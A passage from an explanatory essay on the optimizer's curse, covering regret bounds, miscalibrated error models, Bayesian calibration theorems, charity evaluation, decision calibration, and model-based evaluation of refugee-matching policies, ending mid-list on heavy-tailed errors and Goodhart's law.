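The left-hand side is the regret. The right-hand side is at most the largest overestimate among the N options plus the largest underestimate. The earlier derivation showed that the largest of N normal errors with a standard deviation of s averages no more than s√(2 ln N). That derivation used only one property of the normal distribution, which is that the average of exp(t·e) is at most exp(t²s²/2) for every t. Statisticians call errors with this property sub-Gaussian, and they are thin-tailed in the sense that extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of scale s. Applying the limit to both terms gives

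expected regret ≤ 2s√(2 ln N).

The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so it rises only from about 6.1s for 100 options to about 10.5s for a million. The errors do not have to be independent. An error that all options share cancels out of e(c) − e(b), so s needs to cover only the part of the error that varies between options.

If the agent fixes its options in advance and its estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero. The expected regret is then at most the average of e(c), which is the expected disappointment. This is at most s√(2 ln N), half the earlier bound.

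Anyone who expects a powerful planner to suffer only mild disappointment can find their best support in this result, since it allows an enormous increase in search at a modest cost. It rests on several assumptions:

- The error in each option's estimate averages zero.
- The errors are thin-tailed, and a single scale s covers every option the agent might consider.
- The errors are independent of the true values.
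- The agent settles on its list of options before it sees any estimates.
- The agent is estimating what its designers want, and not a proxy for it.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound on regret is proportional to the size of the errors, regardless of how much is at stake in the choice. In Yudkowsky's example, s is $100 and N is 10, so the bound is about $429. The best and worst actions differ by only $30, so the bound is no use there. Regret is sure to be mild only if s is small compared with the differences between options.

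Many planners do not settle on a list in advance. They estimate the value of a batch of plans, generate new plans similar to the best ones, and repeat. The bound still applies if N counts every plan the search could have produced, but it then needs the factor of two because the errors now affect which plans the agent compares. A plan with 50 yes-or-no steps has about 10¹⁵ possible versions, which gives a bound of 16.7s, only about 60% more than the bound for a million options.

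Errors that grow as the search moves away from familiar options are a more serious problem. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their planners violate the bound's assumptions and treat the bound as a source of hypotheses to test experimentally. Their models' errors have a nonzero average, depend on the action, and grow with distance from the training data. Searching a million options instead of 100 raises the bound by 73%, but searching plans with errors ten times as large raises it tenfold.

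## What if the agent is wrong about its own errors?

An agent can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still be badly disappointed if its prior or error model is wrong. Whether it also chooses badly depends on the mistake. If it underestimates the noise in all its estimates equally, it still picks the right option but expects too much of it. If it does not realize that a few estimates are much noisier than the rest, it will probably pick one of those.

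### Underestimating every error

Suppose a planner's options have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner believes its errors also have a standard deviation of 1, so it halves every estimate. If the errors actually have a standard deviation of 2, the estimates have a variance of 5, and the planner should keep only a fifth of each.

With 1,000 plans, the top estimate averages 7.2, and the planner expects a value of 3.6 but gets 1.45. With a million plans, it expects 5.4 and gets 2.2. It gets 40% of what it expects however many plans it searches. The average disappointment grows from 2.2 to 3.3, but the value obtained also grows by half. A planner with the right error model would have picked the same plan in each case, because the noise is equal across plans.

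As before, the inflated expectation can distort a comparison with an outside option. With 1,000 plans, the planner would turn down a guaranteed 3 for a plan worth 1.45. It would also put too many resources into further search. It expects to gain 1.8 by going from 1,000 plans to a million, but the real gain is 0.7, so if the extra search uses resources worth 1, the planner ends up worse off.

A prior that is too wide has a similar effect. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people tend to express ignorance with a prior wider than the spread of the true values, so they shrink their estimates too little. In the earlier example with ten options, an agent that assumed the true values had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1 would shrink its top estimate by only 10%, so it would expect 1.96 and get 1.09.

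### A few unreliable plans among a million

Now suppose the planner is right about most of its errors. It has a million plans, and for 99% of them the errors do have a standard deviation of 1. For the other 1%, the standard deviation is 10, and the planner does not know this group exists.

The highest estimate among the 990,000 ordinary plans averages 6.9. Among the 10,000 unreliable ones it averages 38.7, so the planner almost always picks an unreliable plan. It halves the estimate and expects 19.4. With noise this large, it should have kept only 1/101 of the estimate, so the plan is worth 0.4 on average. The best-looking ordinary plan is worth 3.4 on average. The planner would have done better choosing from just ten ordinary plans, where the best-looking one is worth 1.09 on average.

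The table compares this planner with three others that see the same million estimates.

| What the planner assumes about its errors | Estimate of the plan it picks | Value it expects | Value it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a standard deviation of 1 | 38.7 | 19.4 | 0.4 |
| All have a standard deviation of 1, and it learns its prior from the estimates | 38.7 | 38.3 | 0.4 |
| 1% of plans have a standard deviation of 10, but it does not know which | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
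| 1% of plans have a standard deviation of 10, and it knows which | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The planner in the third row passes over thousands of higher estimates because, like the evaluator who could not tell which charities were speculative, it treats very high estimates (here, above about 4.3) as a bad sign. It is not disappointed on average, but it gets 1.5 less than a planner that knows which plans to distrust. The planner in the first row, which suspects nothing, gets another 1.5 less.

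*AISC team report*, a 2023 study from AI Safety Camp, found the same pattern when noise varied continuously from option to option. Options with moderate estimates were much better than those with the highest estimates, and at very high estimates the expected true value fell back toward the prior mean.

The second row shows how learning can make things worse. Learning the prior from the estimates works well if the agent knows how large its errors are. This planner is sure that its errors are small, so it must attribute the extreme estimates to extreme true values. Under Tweedie's formula, it then keeps almost the whole estimate. The same happens in the first example. A planner that finds a variance of 5 in its estimates and subtracts an error variance of 1 concludes that the true values have a variance of 4, so it keeps 80% of its top estimate. With 1,000 plans, it expects 5.8 instead of 3.6,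 but it still gets 1.45.

About 2,400 of the million estimates are above 7, where the planner's original model predicts fewer than one. This excess is a warning, but the planner cannot tell from the estimates alone whether some plans are extraordinarily good or it has misjudged them.

### Realizability

A Bayesian planner will not necessarily discover such mistakes as evidence comes in. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning eliminates predictable disappointment, but later withdrew the claim. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), he points out that it is trivially true if "predictable" means predictable by the agent's own probabilities. He wants a stronger guarantee, that nobody can improve the agent's estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. Bayesian updating does not provide this. An agent can update on many cases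 in which its estimates were too high and still overestimate.

The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, which means one of the agent's hypotheses is true. The agent doesn't need to know which one, but it must give that hypothesis some weight. If none of its hypotheses is true, its model is misspecified.

Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a third of the time or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by dozens, and there is a 94% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses. If the tossing continues, the side that was behind will eventually get far enough ahead to make the agent just as sure of the other hypothesis. The agent never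 settles on one hypothesis, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. Demski mentions this kind of endless oscillation as a classic problem of learning without realizability.

Demski thinks that an agent cannot expect realizability in the real world, because it is a small part of that world. Unlike a chess program, which can store the exact rules of chess, a planner that runs a company cannot store an exact model of the economy, because the economy contains the planner itself, its rivals and their models of the planner. He therefore doubts the common advice to use a sufficiently broad prior. A broad prior protects an agent from overconfidence among the possibilities it has listed, but gives no weight to those it has left out.

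Some learning methods guarantee calibration without realizability, but only after enough cases. Demski warns that this helps little with extreme values the agent has rarely met. This limitation is serious for an optimizer because its chosen option usually has one of the most extreme estimates it has ever seen.

One defender of the Bayesian approach agreed that realizability is necessary but thought designers could achieve it when an AI is learning what people want. They could define the correct answer as the output of a specified procedure and include every possible output among the AI's hypotheses. The defender added that the AI would not need to foresee every problem, as long as it would recognize a problem when one arose. Demski replied that methods that don't require realizability would probably be more robust, partly because people do not have exact preferences for an AI to find. Even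 if the defender is right about goals, the proposal does not give the AI a correct model of its own estimation errors.

### Can a Bayesian expect to be calibrated?

Statisticians had debated this question for decades. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day after learning the previous day's weather. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability. A critic can choose any subset of days, but must decide whether to include each day before seeing its weather. If the subset is infinite, the forecaster must believe with probability one that his average forecast on those days will match the actual frequency of rain.

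The theorem describes what the forecaster believes about himself, and he may be wrong. Suppose he also forecasts temperatures, and each day names a figure that he thinks the temperature is equally likely to be above or below. After 100 days, the temperature has been above his figure 80 times. By his own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. Yet his next figure already takes all those days into account, so he must still think it equally likely to be too high or too low. If he raises it because his past figures were too low, he is admitting that it was not his real forecast. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster must dismiss the possibility that he is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. He found this hard to accept, and it shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

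Dawid also shows when the forecaster's confidence is justified. If his model includes the true distribution of the data, he will, under mild conditions, learn it and actually become calibrated. Otherwise he may look calibrated overall but be miscalibrated on a subset of the data. Suppose it rains on 80% of days that follow a rainy day and on 20% of days that follow a dry one, so that half of all days are rainy. A forecaster who treats the days as independent will learn to say 50% every day. His forecasts are calibrated over all days but far too low for days after rain. An optimizer's estimates can likewise be calibrated over all its options but miscalibrated for the ones it chooses.

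*Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the documentation for the statistics program Stan, describes a test in which a researcher draws a true value from a model's prior, uses it to simulate data, and then has the model estimate the value from those data. The model's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time because the researcher drew that value from the model's own prior. Real values may not follow that prior, so the result doesn't guarantee that the model's intervals will be calibrated in practice.

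Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) ruled this out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. For any forecaster, we can imagine a world in which the real chance of rain depends on his forecast and always differs from it. If the chance is 80% whenever he says 30%, for example, it will rain on 80% of the days when he gives that forecast.

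Belot (2013) goes further in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, arguing that such failures are the norm. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding stretches of snowy and snowless days to an endless record. One player wants the forecaster to be calibrated, and the other wants him to fail. On her turns, the hostile player makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. She continues until the average error is at least 25 percentage points on either the days with forecasts below 50% or the remaining days. Her opponent can reduce the error on his next turn, but she can always raise it again, so the forecaster's errors never settle near zero. The game comes from topology, where a winning strategy for the hostile player means that the records on which the forecaster succeeds are a negligible part of all possible records. Belot finds it troubling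 that a Bayesian must nevertheless be certain of success.

Belot (2013) applies the same complaint to a Bayesian's certainty that her beliefs will converge to the truth. In reply, *Bayesian humility* (Elga 2015) argues that the complaint has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, a rule for adding up the probabilities of infinitely many events. Without this rule, a Bayesian can doubt that her beliefs will converge. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando 2024) shows that whether convergence is typical in Belot's sense depends on the question the agent is trying to settle. It is typical for several natural classes of question, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not.

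Zaffora Blando also gives an example suggesting that this sense of "typical" has little to do with probability. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability one, yet the sequences in which this happens are topologically negligible. Belot's theorem therefore does not show that a planner is likely to be miscalibrated in the world it inhabits. Oakes's result is narrower but harder to avoid, because it rules out any prior that guarantees calibration in every possible world. To be calibrated, a planner needs a model that fits its world, and coherence alone cannot provide one.

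### The debate over wrong-way reductions

Charity evaluators face the same problem in practice. Chris Smith, who is not the Smith of Smith and Winkler, wrote Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He had spent two and a half years as a research analyst at GiveWell, where he was mainly responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses. He thinks Smith and Winkler's correction may be excellent for an organization with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of how the projects turned out. Charity evaluators seldom have such data, because few programmes have had their impact rigorously measured and some causes are so new that there is nothing to measure yet.

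Chris Smith believes that Bayesian corrections for the optimizer's curse are usually "wrong-way reductions," David Chapman's term for simple solutions to hard problems that turn out to be more problematic than the problems themselves. Such solutions often require something people do not have. Smith argues that these corrections require a well-grounded prior, which people usually lack. One common substitute is to treat all outcomes as equally likely, which he considers a good rule in some situations and a terrible one in others. Another is Karnofsky's suggestion that evaluators rely on an intuitive prior without trying to formalize it. Smith sees this as ordinary critical thinking under another name. He argues that anyone who really had a prior could write it down and do the calculation.

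He is especially wary of what he calls "hazy probabilities". One atheist might say the probability that an all-powerful god exists is 10%, another 1% and a third 0.001%. All three would call it low, but the highest figure is ten thousand times the lowest. His own estimate of the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime wavered between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and he settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He thinks that when people make many such guesses, some causes will look promising only because of ignorance or error.

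The essay's most persistent critic replied that one can always specify a prior, and that every method of reasoning rests on unproven assumptions. Dropping explicit probabilities does not help, since an evaluator who ranks charities by intuition, or by how many different models favour them, will also tend to pick those that the method overrates. The critic asked for advice that would apply to someone choosing the best project but not to someone assessing a random one, and found only the Bayesian correction in the essay.

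Another participant answered that the zero-disappointment theorem holds even for a bad prior, and described a case in which such a prior leads to bad choices. In a version with specific numbers, an agent wants the coin that lands heads most often and knows that one coin lands heads 80% of the time. The other 100 coins are all fair, but the agent does not know this and considers every frequency of heads equally likely for each of them. It tosses each of these 100 coins four times. If a coin lands heads every time, the agent expects heads on 83% of its future tosses and prefers it to the known coin. The chance that at least one of the 100 coins does this is 99.8%, so the agent picks the best coin only 0.2% of the time. An agent choosing at random would pick it 1% of the time.

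The critic objected that this example relies on information the agent lacks, and that an agent with a bad prior should improve it. In this case it could. If every frequency of heads were equally common, about 20 of the 100 coins would land heads on all four tosses, but if all the coins were fair, only about six would. An agent that learned its prior from all the coins together would soon notice the difference. But it can do this only because it knows exactly how tosses produce errors. A charity evaluator who finds a wide spread of estimates does not know how much of it comes from real differences between programmes rather than from errors.

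The critic is right that an evaluator gains nothing by refusing to specify a prior, because giving up explicit probabilities leaves the errors in place and makes them harder to find. However, specifying a prior does not make it accurate, and the choice of prior can change the decision. In the earlier example with ten options, the top estimate shrinks to 0.44 if the evaluator thinks true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only to 1.96 if the evaluator thinks it is 3. An evaluator who could choose a safe project worth 1 instead would do so under the first prior but not the second.

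GiveWell replied that it took the problem seriously but had found no promising way to adjust its models for it. It has since begun making some adjustments but says it does not know whether they are right. To find out, it would have to compare its best guesses with the true values, which it typically cannot observe.

### Priors over priors

An agent that doubts its prior or its error model could assign probabilities to several alternatives. Averaging over them gives a single joint distribution of true values and estimates. Adding further levels of doubt only produces another such distribution, so formally there is no infinite regress. That result does not show whether the doubts make the agent more accurate.

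Suppose the planner's estimates for its 1,000 plans have a variance of 5, and it considers two explanations equally likely. Either the true values have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, or the reverse. It should keep 80% of each estimate in the first case and 20% in the second, so on average it should keep half and expect 3.6 from its top plan. Both explanations predict the same pattern of estimates, so the planner will still consider them equally likely however many plans it evaluates.

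Measuring the outcome of one plan can distinguish the two explanations, which even a billion estimates cannot do. If the planner carries out its top plan, the large-error explanation predicts a result of about 1.45 and the other predicts about 5.8, each give or take 0.9. A result of 1.45 favours large errors by more than 100,000 to 1. A planner that includes the truth among its hypotheses and sees how its choices turn out can therefore correct itself quickly, at least if one bad choice is tolerable. However, *AISC team report* warns that an AI may have no reliable way to update its beliefs about what people value once it is in use. In that case its behaviour depends heavily on the prior its designers gave it.

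Even with plenty of data, a planner that is unsure how large its errors are will not choose better unless it considers that their size might differ from plan to plan. In the earlier example of a million plans with a hidden 1%, suppose the planner doesn't know how large its errors are but assumes they are equally large for every plan. The estimates have a variance of about 3, of which the true values account for 1, so it concludes that its errors have a variance of 2. It now keeps a third of each estimate and expects 12.9 from its top plan, down from 19.4, but it still picks the same plan and gets 0.4.

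*AISC team report* argues that an agent generally cannot use the ideal beliefs its information would support, so it acts on an approximation, and maximizing under that approximation brings the original problem back. If the agent models the gap between its beliefs and the ideal ones, that model is an approximation too. The team hopes that Bayesian reasoning reduces the harm at the first level but expects little from further levels, because another level could capture the agent's knowledge better only if the agent had formed its beliefs poorly in the first place.

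Dawid proposed giving up strict coherence. He thought a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and modify or replace them when they clearly conflict with what happens. A planner that expected 12.9 and got 0.4 would then look for a new error model instead of blaming bad luck. Dawid admitted that the replacement is not guaranteed to be better calibrated. In a published comment on his paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane traced the difficulty to the theorem's requirement that the forecaster decide in advance how he would respond to every possible future discovery, including new meteorological theories. Kadane considered this beyond human capability.

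## Can a well-tested model still mislead an optimizer?

A model can pass every standard test on past data and still mislead an agent that optimizes over its predictions. These tests measure errors over all the cases in a data set, but an optimizer acts only on the cases it picks, and the model's errors may be concentrated in those cases.

### Calibrated on average, wrong about the winner

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 plans a 90% chance of success. Of the 990 ordinary plans, 900 (90.9%) would succeed. The other ten are unusual and would all fail. Since 900 of the 1,000 plans would succeed, the forecast is perfectly calibrated over the whole set.

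An agent cannot choose between these plans by forecast alone, because the forecast is the same for all of them. But suppose a successful ordinary plan pays $1 million and a successful unusual one would pay $1.2 million. The agent then values the ordinary plans at $900,000 each and the unusual ones at $1.08 million, so it picks an unusual plan and gets nothing. Picking at random would have earned it $900,000 on average.

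Testing a random sample of 100 plans would probably not reveal the problem. The sample has a 35% chance of containing no unusual plans. A typical sample contains one, and its failure would not stand out among the roughly ten failures the forecast predicts. Testing the unusual plans separately would expose the error quickly. If their chance of success really were 90%, three of them would all fail only one time in 1,000.

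### Calibration for a stated set of decisions

Stricter kinds of calibration check more than the overall average. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares several of them for models that assign probabilities to a list of classes, such as seven types of skin lesion. Confidence calibration covers only the class with the highest predicted probability. If that probability is 80%, the class should be correct 80% of the time. Classwise calibration checks the probability of each class separately. Distribution calibration is much stricter, because it requires that among all patients who receive the same full list of probabilities, the actual frequency of every class matches the list. Any decision-maker could rely on such a forecast, but the number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of classes, and so can the amount of data needed to check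 them.

Zhao and colleagues propose decision calibration as a feasible alternative. Suppose a hospital uses the forecasts to decide whether to treat each patient. Its loss function gives the cost of every combination of disease and action, and its decision rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The hospital can use the forecasts to predict its average loss before it learns any outcomes. Decision calibration requires this prediction to be correct, not only for the hospital's own rule but for a whole set of loss functions and decision rules. In symbols, for every loss function ℓ and decision rule δ in the set,

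E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p(X)))].

Here X is a randomly chosen patient, p(X) is the forecast for that patient, Y is the patient's actual condition, and Ŷ is a condition drawn at random from the forecast.

The hospital's average disappointment is then zero. It also cannot do better by switching to another rule in the set, because its own rule has the lowest predicted loss, and predicted and actual losses are equal for every rule in the set. Confidence, classwise and distribution calibration are special cases that protect different sets of decision-makers. Confidence calibration, for example, is enough for someone who only has to choose between naming the most likely disease and saying "I don't know".

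If decision-makers have at most K actions to choose from, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with K and the number of classes. The paper's algorithm searches for the way of sorting cases into K groups, based on their forecasts, that makes the forecasts furthest off on average. It corrects each group by its average error and then repeats the search. In a test on skin lesion images, before the correction, the hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than predicted. Afterward, they were almost equal to the prediction. The benefit was smaller on a task with 1,000 classes.

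Users of the method must specify in advance which loss functions it should cover, or at least the number of actions, and must have outcomes for a sample of cases like those it will later be applied to. According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), one forecaster can satisfy the requirement for several decision problems at once. Acting as if the forecasts were exact then gives the best worst-case result of any policy that uses only the forecasts.

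Because of that last condition, decision calibration would not catch the error in the 1,000 plans. A rule that uses only the forecast treats all the plans alike, and over all the plans the forecast is right. The agent went wrong because it also considered the payoff. Catching its mistake requires multicalibration. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) explains that a test of ordinary calibration can use only the prediction, while a test of multicalibration can also use features of the case. A test limited to plans with high payoffs would find that the forecast was 90% but none of the plans succeeded.

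Someone still has to decide which features to test. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) applies multicalibration to matching problems, and its guarantee covers only a given family of policies. Zhao and colleagues warn that strong guarantees become much harder to obtain when rules can depend directly on complex inputs such as medical images.

### Using a model to evaluate a policy

The same problem affects researchers who use past data to design better policies. A policy is a rule that picks a decision for each person, such as which discount to offer a customer. To estimate how well a new policy would have worked, researchers need to know what would have happened to people under decisions they didn't receive. The model-based method uses a model to predict these outcomes. A model-free method called inverse probability weighting uses only people who received the decision that the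 new policy recommends for them. It gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it, so a person who had a one in ten chance counts ten times.

Bastani and colleagues found 53 *Management Science* papers that used the model-based method, and 35 of them evaluated the policy with the same model they had used to choose it. Only nine papers gave a confidence interval for the gain, and none of the intervals accounted for the effect of optimizing.

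Many of the papers offered no defence of the method. The others relied on one or more of these justifications:

- The model is accurate on data it was not trained on, gives stable results when researchers retrain it, and is calibrated.
- Past decisions were random, so people who received different treatments are comparable.
- The model is well specified, which means that the true process is among those it could learn.
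- The researchers used sample splitting, choosing the policy with a model trained on one part of the data and evaluating it with a model trained on another.

Sample splitting removes the optimizer's curse in its original form. A fresh, unbiased estimate of the winning option is correct on average, because its error did not influence the choice.

The bias of a model-based evaluation is the evaluating model's average prediction error on the decisions the policy makes. Sample splitting ensures that random noise in these predictions is independent of the policy. It cannot remove an error that the evaluating model shares with the model used to choose the policy, and Bastani and colleagues construct two examples of such shared errors.

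### An accurate model with the wrong shape

In the first example, researchers want to find the best dose of a treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the benefit rises linearly from 0 at a dose of 0 to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls linearly back to 0 at a dose of 1. The researchers have unlimited, noiseless data from doses chosen uniformly at random. They fit a straight line through the origin, which is misspecified because a straight line cannot rise and then fall.

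The slope that minimizes the squared error is the average of dose times benefit divided by the average of the squared dose, which is 33.17 / (1/3) = 99.5. For any dose up to 0.99, the model's prediction is within 1.5 of the truth. Over all doses, it explains 96% of the variation in benefit. But the predicted benefit keeps rising with dose, so the optimizer picks a dose of 1. The model predicts a benefit of 99.5 there, but the actual benefit is 0, so the disappointment is 99.5 and the regret is 100.

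Random assignment doesn't help here. Neither does sample splitting, because with unlimited data, a second model trained on a separate sample would be the same line.

Bastani and colleagues also describe the model as calibrated, but that depends on how narrow a range of predictions one checks. In the top tenth of its predictions, the average prediction is 94.5 and the average benefit is 90.9, a gap that a researcher might accept. In the top hundredth, the averages are 99 and 50. A calibration test would therefore reveal the error if it focused on the highest predictions, which are the ones that matter to an optimizer.

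Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a benefit to collapse between doses of 0.99 and 1. They needed such a sharp drop because their example has only one input. They argue that with dozens of inputs, there are many more rare combinations for which a simple model can be badly wrong without losing much accuracy overall.

### A well-specified model that still misleads

Their other example satisfies all four justifications. An agency can send refugees to location A or location B. Each refugee has a score x, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across refugees. The outcome is 10x plus noise in either location, so no policy can improve on any other. In the past, the agency assigned refugees at random but sent nearly all of them to B.

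The model allows the score to matter more in one location than in the other. It has one coefficient for the score, another for any additional effect of the score in B, and a third for the location itself. The correct values are 10, 0 and 0, so the model is well specified. However, almost all the data come from B, where the effect of the score depends only on the sum of the first two coefficients. The data show that this sum is 10 but barely constrain how it is divided between the two.

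Researchers usually handle such uncertainty with regularization, which penalizes large coefficients to keep a model from fitting noise. Ridge regression, the version used here, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. Coefficients of 5 and 5 give a sum of 50, while 10 and 0 give 100, so a strong enough penalty leads to a nearly even split. The model then correctly predicts 10x in B but wrongly predicts 5x in A.

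For a refugee with a score of −1, the model predicts −10 in B and −5 in A. The policy therefore sends everyone with a negative score to A. The model predicts that this will raise the average outcome by about 2, but it will not raise it. A model trained on fresh data would divide the coefficient in the same way, so sample splitting would show the same false gain. If 1% of past refugees went to A, the mistake adds only 0.25 to the mean squared error, while the outcomes have a variance of about 101.

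If the share of refugees sent to A stayed the same, enough data would correct the model. In the proof, that share shrinks as the sample grows, which prevents this correction.

Regularization causes the curse in this example even though it is a form of shrinkage. Ridge regression gives the same coefficients as a Bayesian posterior mean with a normal prior centred on zero. If the true coefficients came from that prior, the predicted gain would be right on average, because location would sometimes matter more than the model predicts. In this example location never matters, and the prior is a poor guide.

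In both examples, optimizing changes where the model needs to be accurate. Only 1% of the past data came from doses above 0.99, but the optimizer gives everyone a dose of 1. Very few refugees went to A in the past, but the new policy sends half of all refugees there. Tests on past data give these cases almost no weight.

### The refugee-matching simulation

Bastani and colleagues then tested the model-based method in a realistic setting. Two groups had trained models to predict whether a refugee would find work in each possible location, and used them to design better assignments. Both groups reported that their assignments would raise employment, with estimates ranging from 22% to 75%.

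The simulation copies the American setting of one of these studies, published by Bansak and colleagues in 2018. It has 43 locations with limited places, 33,000 refugees for training the model and 1,000 for testing. A refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal component and a location component. Some refugees are more employable and some locations have more jobs, but no refugee is especially suited to any location. If two refugees swap places, one gains what the other loses. With every place filled, all assignments therefore have the same expected employment rate, and the true gain from any policy is zero.

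The method from the 2018 study nevertheless estimated a gain of around 60%. It used gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Two other types of model also produced false gains, though smaller ones. All three models were reasonably accurate and calibrated on test data.

The other research group had checked its result by retraining its model on many random resamples of the data and evaluating the same assignment with the new models. In the simulation, this check reduced the false gain for boosted trees but left it large. It did not reduce the false gain at all for LASSO, the type of regression that group had used. It removed most of the bias for a type of random forest, but Bastani and colleagues warn that the same forests were seriously wrong in other versions of the simulation.

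The simulation shows that the model-based method can report a large gain whether or not there is one. As Bastani and colleagues point out, it does not show that the published policies fail. The error caused disappointment but no regret in this simulation, but real assignments could be worse than the ones they replace. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that, for some groups of refugees, existing matching methods would have led to lower employment than an agency's earlier policy.

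### Evaluations that do not depend on the model

Inverse probability weighting gave the right answer on average in the simulation, but individual estimates varied widely. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of the 1,000 test refugees would have gone to the location the new policy recommends. With an employment rate of 34%, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues consider such "medium data" the most dangerous case, because there is enough to train a convincing model but not enough to check its estimates.

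After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, the 2018 team tested its results on real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the model-based gains with those from inverse probability weighting and from a doubly robust method, which starts from the model's predictions and corrects them using the model's errors on refugees who did go to the recommended location. The doubly robust method works if either the assignment probabilities or the model's predictions are right. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals, from two of the paper's ten analyses. In both, the employment rate without the new policy was about 34%.

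| Method | Original data and model | Updated data and model |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Across the ten analyses, most of the intervals exclude zero, and the model-based estimates are not consistently higher than the others. Bansak and colleagues conclude that their results show no evidence of the curse. One explanation they offer is that regularization made their models underestimate how much the right location matters to a refugee, so they may even have understated the gain. However, the analyses reuse much of the same data, and the intervals are wide. The results make it unlikely that the whole gain was an illusion, but the model could still have overstated it by a third or more.

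Even in a randomized experiment, if researchers pick the best-performing option, its measured result is too high on average, as Berman and colleagues note, so they need fresh data or a correction. Weighting also requires that past decision-makers sometimes chose what the new policy recommends. If a planner invents a new kind of plan, there are no past cases to weight, so someone has to try the plan to evaluate it.

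Switzerland has been testing a refugee-matching tool in a large randomized trial since 2020, according to Stanford University, whose researchers helped develop the tool. About half of the asylum seekers receive a recommendation from the tool, and the rest are assigned in the traditional way. Comparing employment in the two groups will show how well the tool works, without relying on the tool's own predictions.

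## When do errors cancel the benefit of searching more?

Searching more helps as long as options with higher estimates still tend to have higher true values. They do if the errors are thin-tailed and independent of the true values. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than under a normal distribution, the best-looking of a million options may be hardly better on average than one picked at random. It would be worse than a random pick only if the errors also tended to inflate the estimates of bad options more than those of good ones.

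### The same search with two kinds of error

We can write each estimate as a true value plus an error, V = μ + e, and assume for now that the error is independent of the true value. An agent that searches widely ends up with an option whose estimate exceeds some high threshold t. To find out what such an option is worth on average, suppose that the true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Integration by parts then gives an exact formula,

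E[μ | V ≥ t] = p(t) / P(V ≥ t),

where p is the density of the estimates. The right-hand side is the rate at which options drop out as the threshold rises, relative to the number still above it. If the rate is 2, raising the threshold by 0.01 eliminates about 2% of the remaining options.

If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, options drop out faster and faster as the threshold t rises. The expected true value of the remaining options is slightly more than t/2, so it is about 5.1 at a threshold of 10 and about 50 at a threshold of 100.

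Now suppose the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Typical errors are only slightly larger than standard normal ones, with half falling within 0.76 of zero rather than 0.67. But the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x³ when x is large. An error above 10 occurs about once in 940 draws, compared with about once in 10²³ for a standard normal error. The share of estimates above t also falls as 1/t³, so options drop out at a rate of about 3/t as the threshold t rises. The expected true value of the remaining options peaks at about 0.9 for a threshold near 2.5, then falls to 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.03 at 100.

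The table shows what this means for an agent that picks the highest estimate.

| Options searched | Average true value of the winner, normal errors | Average true value of the winner, Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

With Student-t errors, searching beyond about 20 options makes the choice worse. The top estimate among a million options averages about 140, and nearly all of it is error.

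The difference comes from how an extreme score is most likely to arise. With normal errors, an estimate of 10 most likely combines a true value of 5 with an error of 5, because two moderately rare events together are far more probable than one extremely rare event. That combination is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. With Student-t errors, a true value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as a true value of 5 with an error of 5.

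Errors with an exponential tail are the borderline case. Each rise in the threshold removes the same proportion of options, so the expected true value levels off. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this three-way split for true values with an upper limit. As the threshold rises, the expected true value approaches the upper limit with normal errors, a plateau with exponential tails, and the average of all options with heavy tails.

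### The general result

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, found general conditions under which selection achieves nothing in the limit. They write about proxies, which are quantities that an agent maximizes in place of what its designers want, but the same mathematics applies to errors of estimation. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The true value and the error are independent, and the true value has a finite mean.
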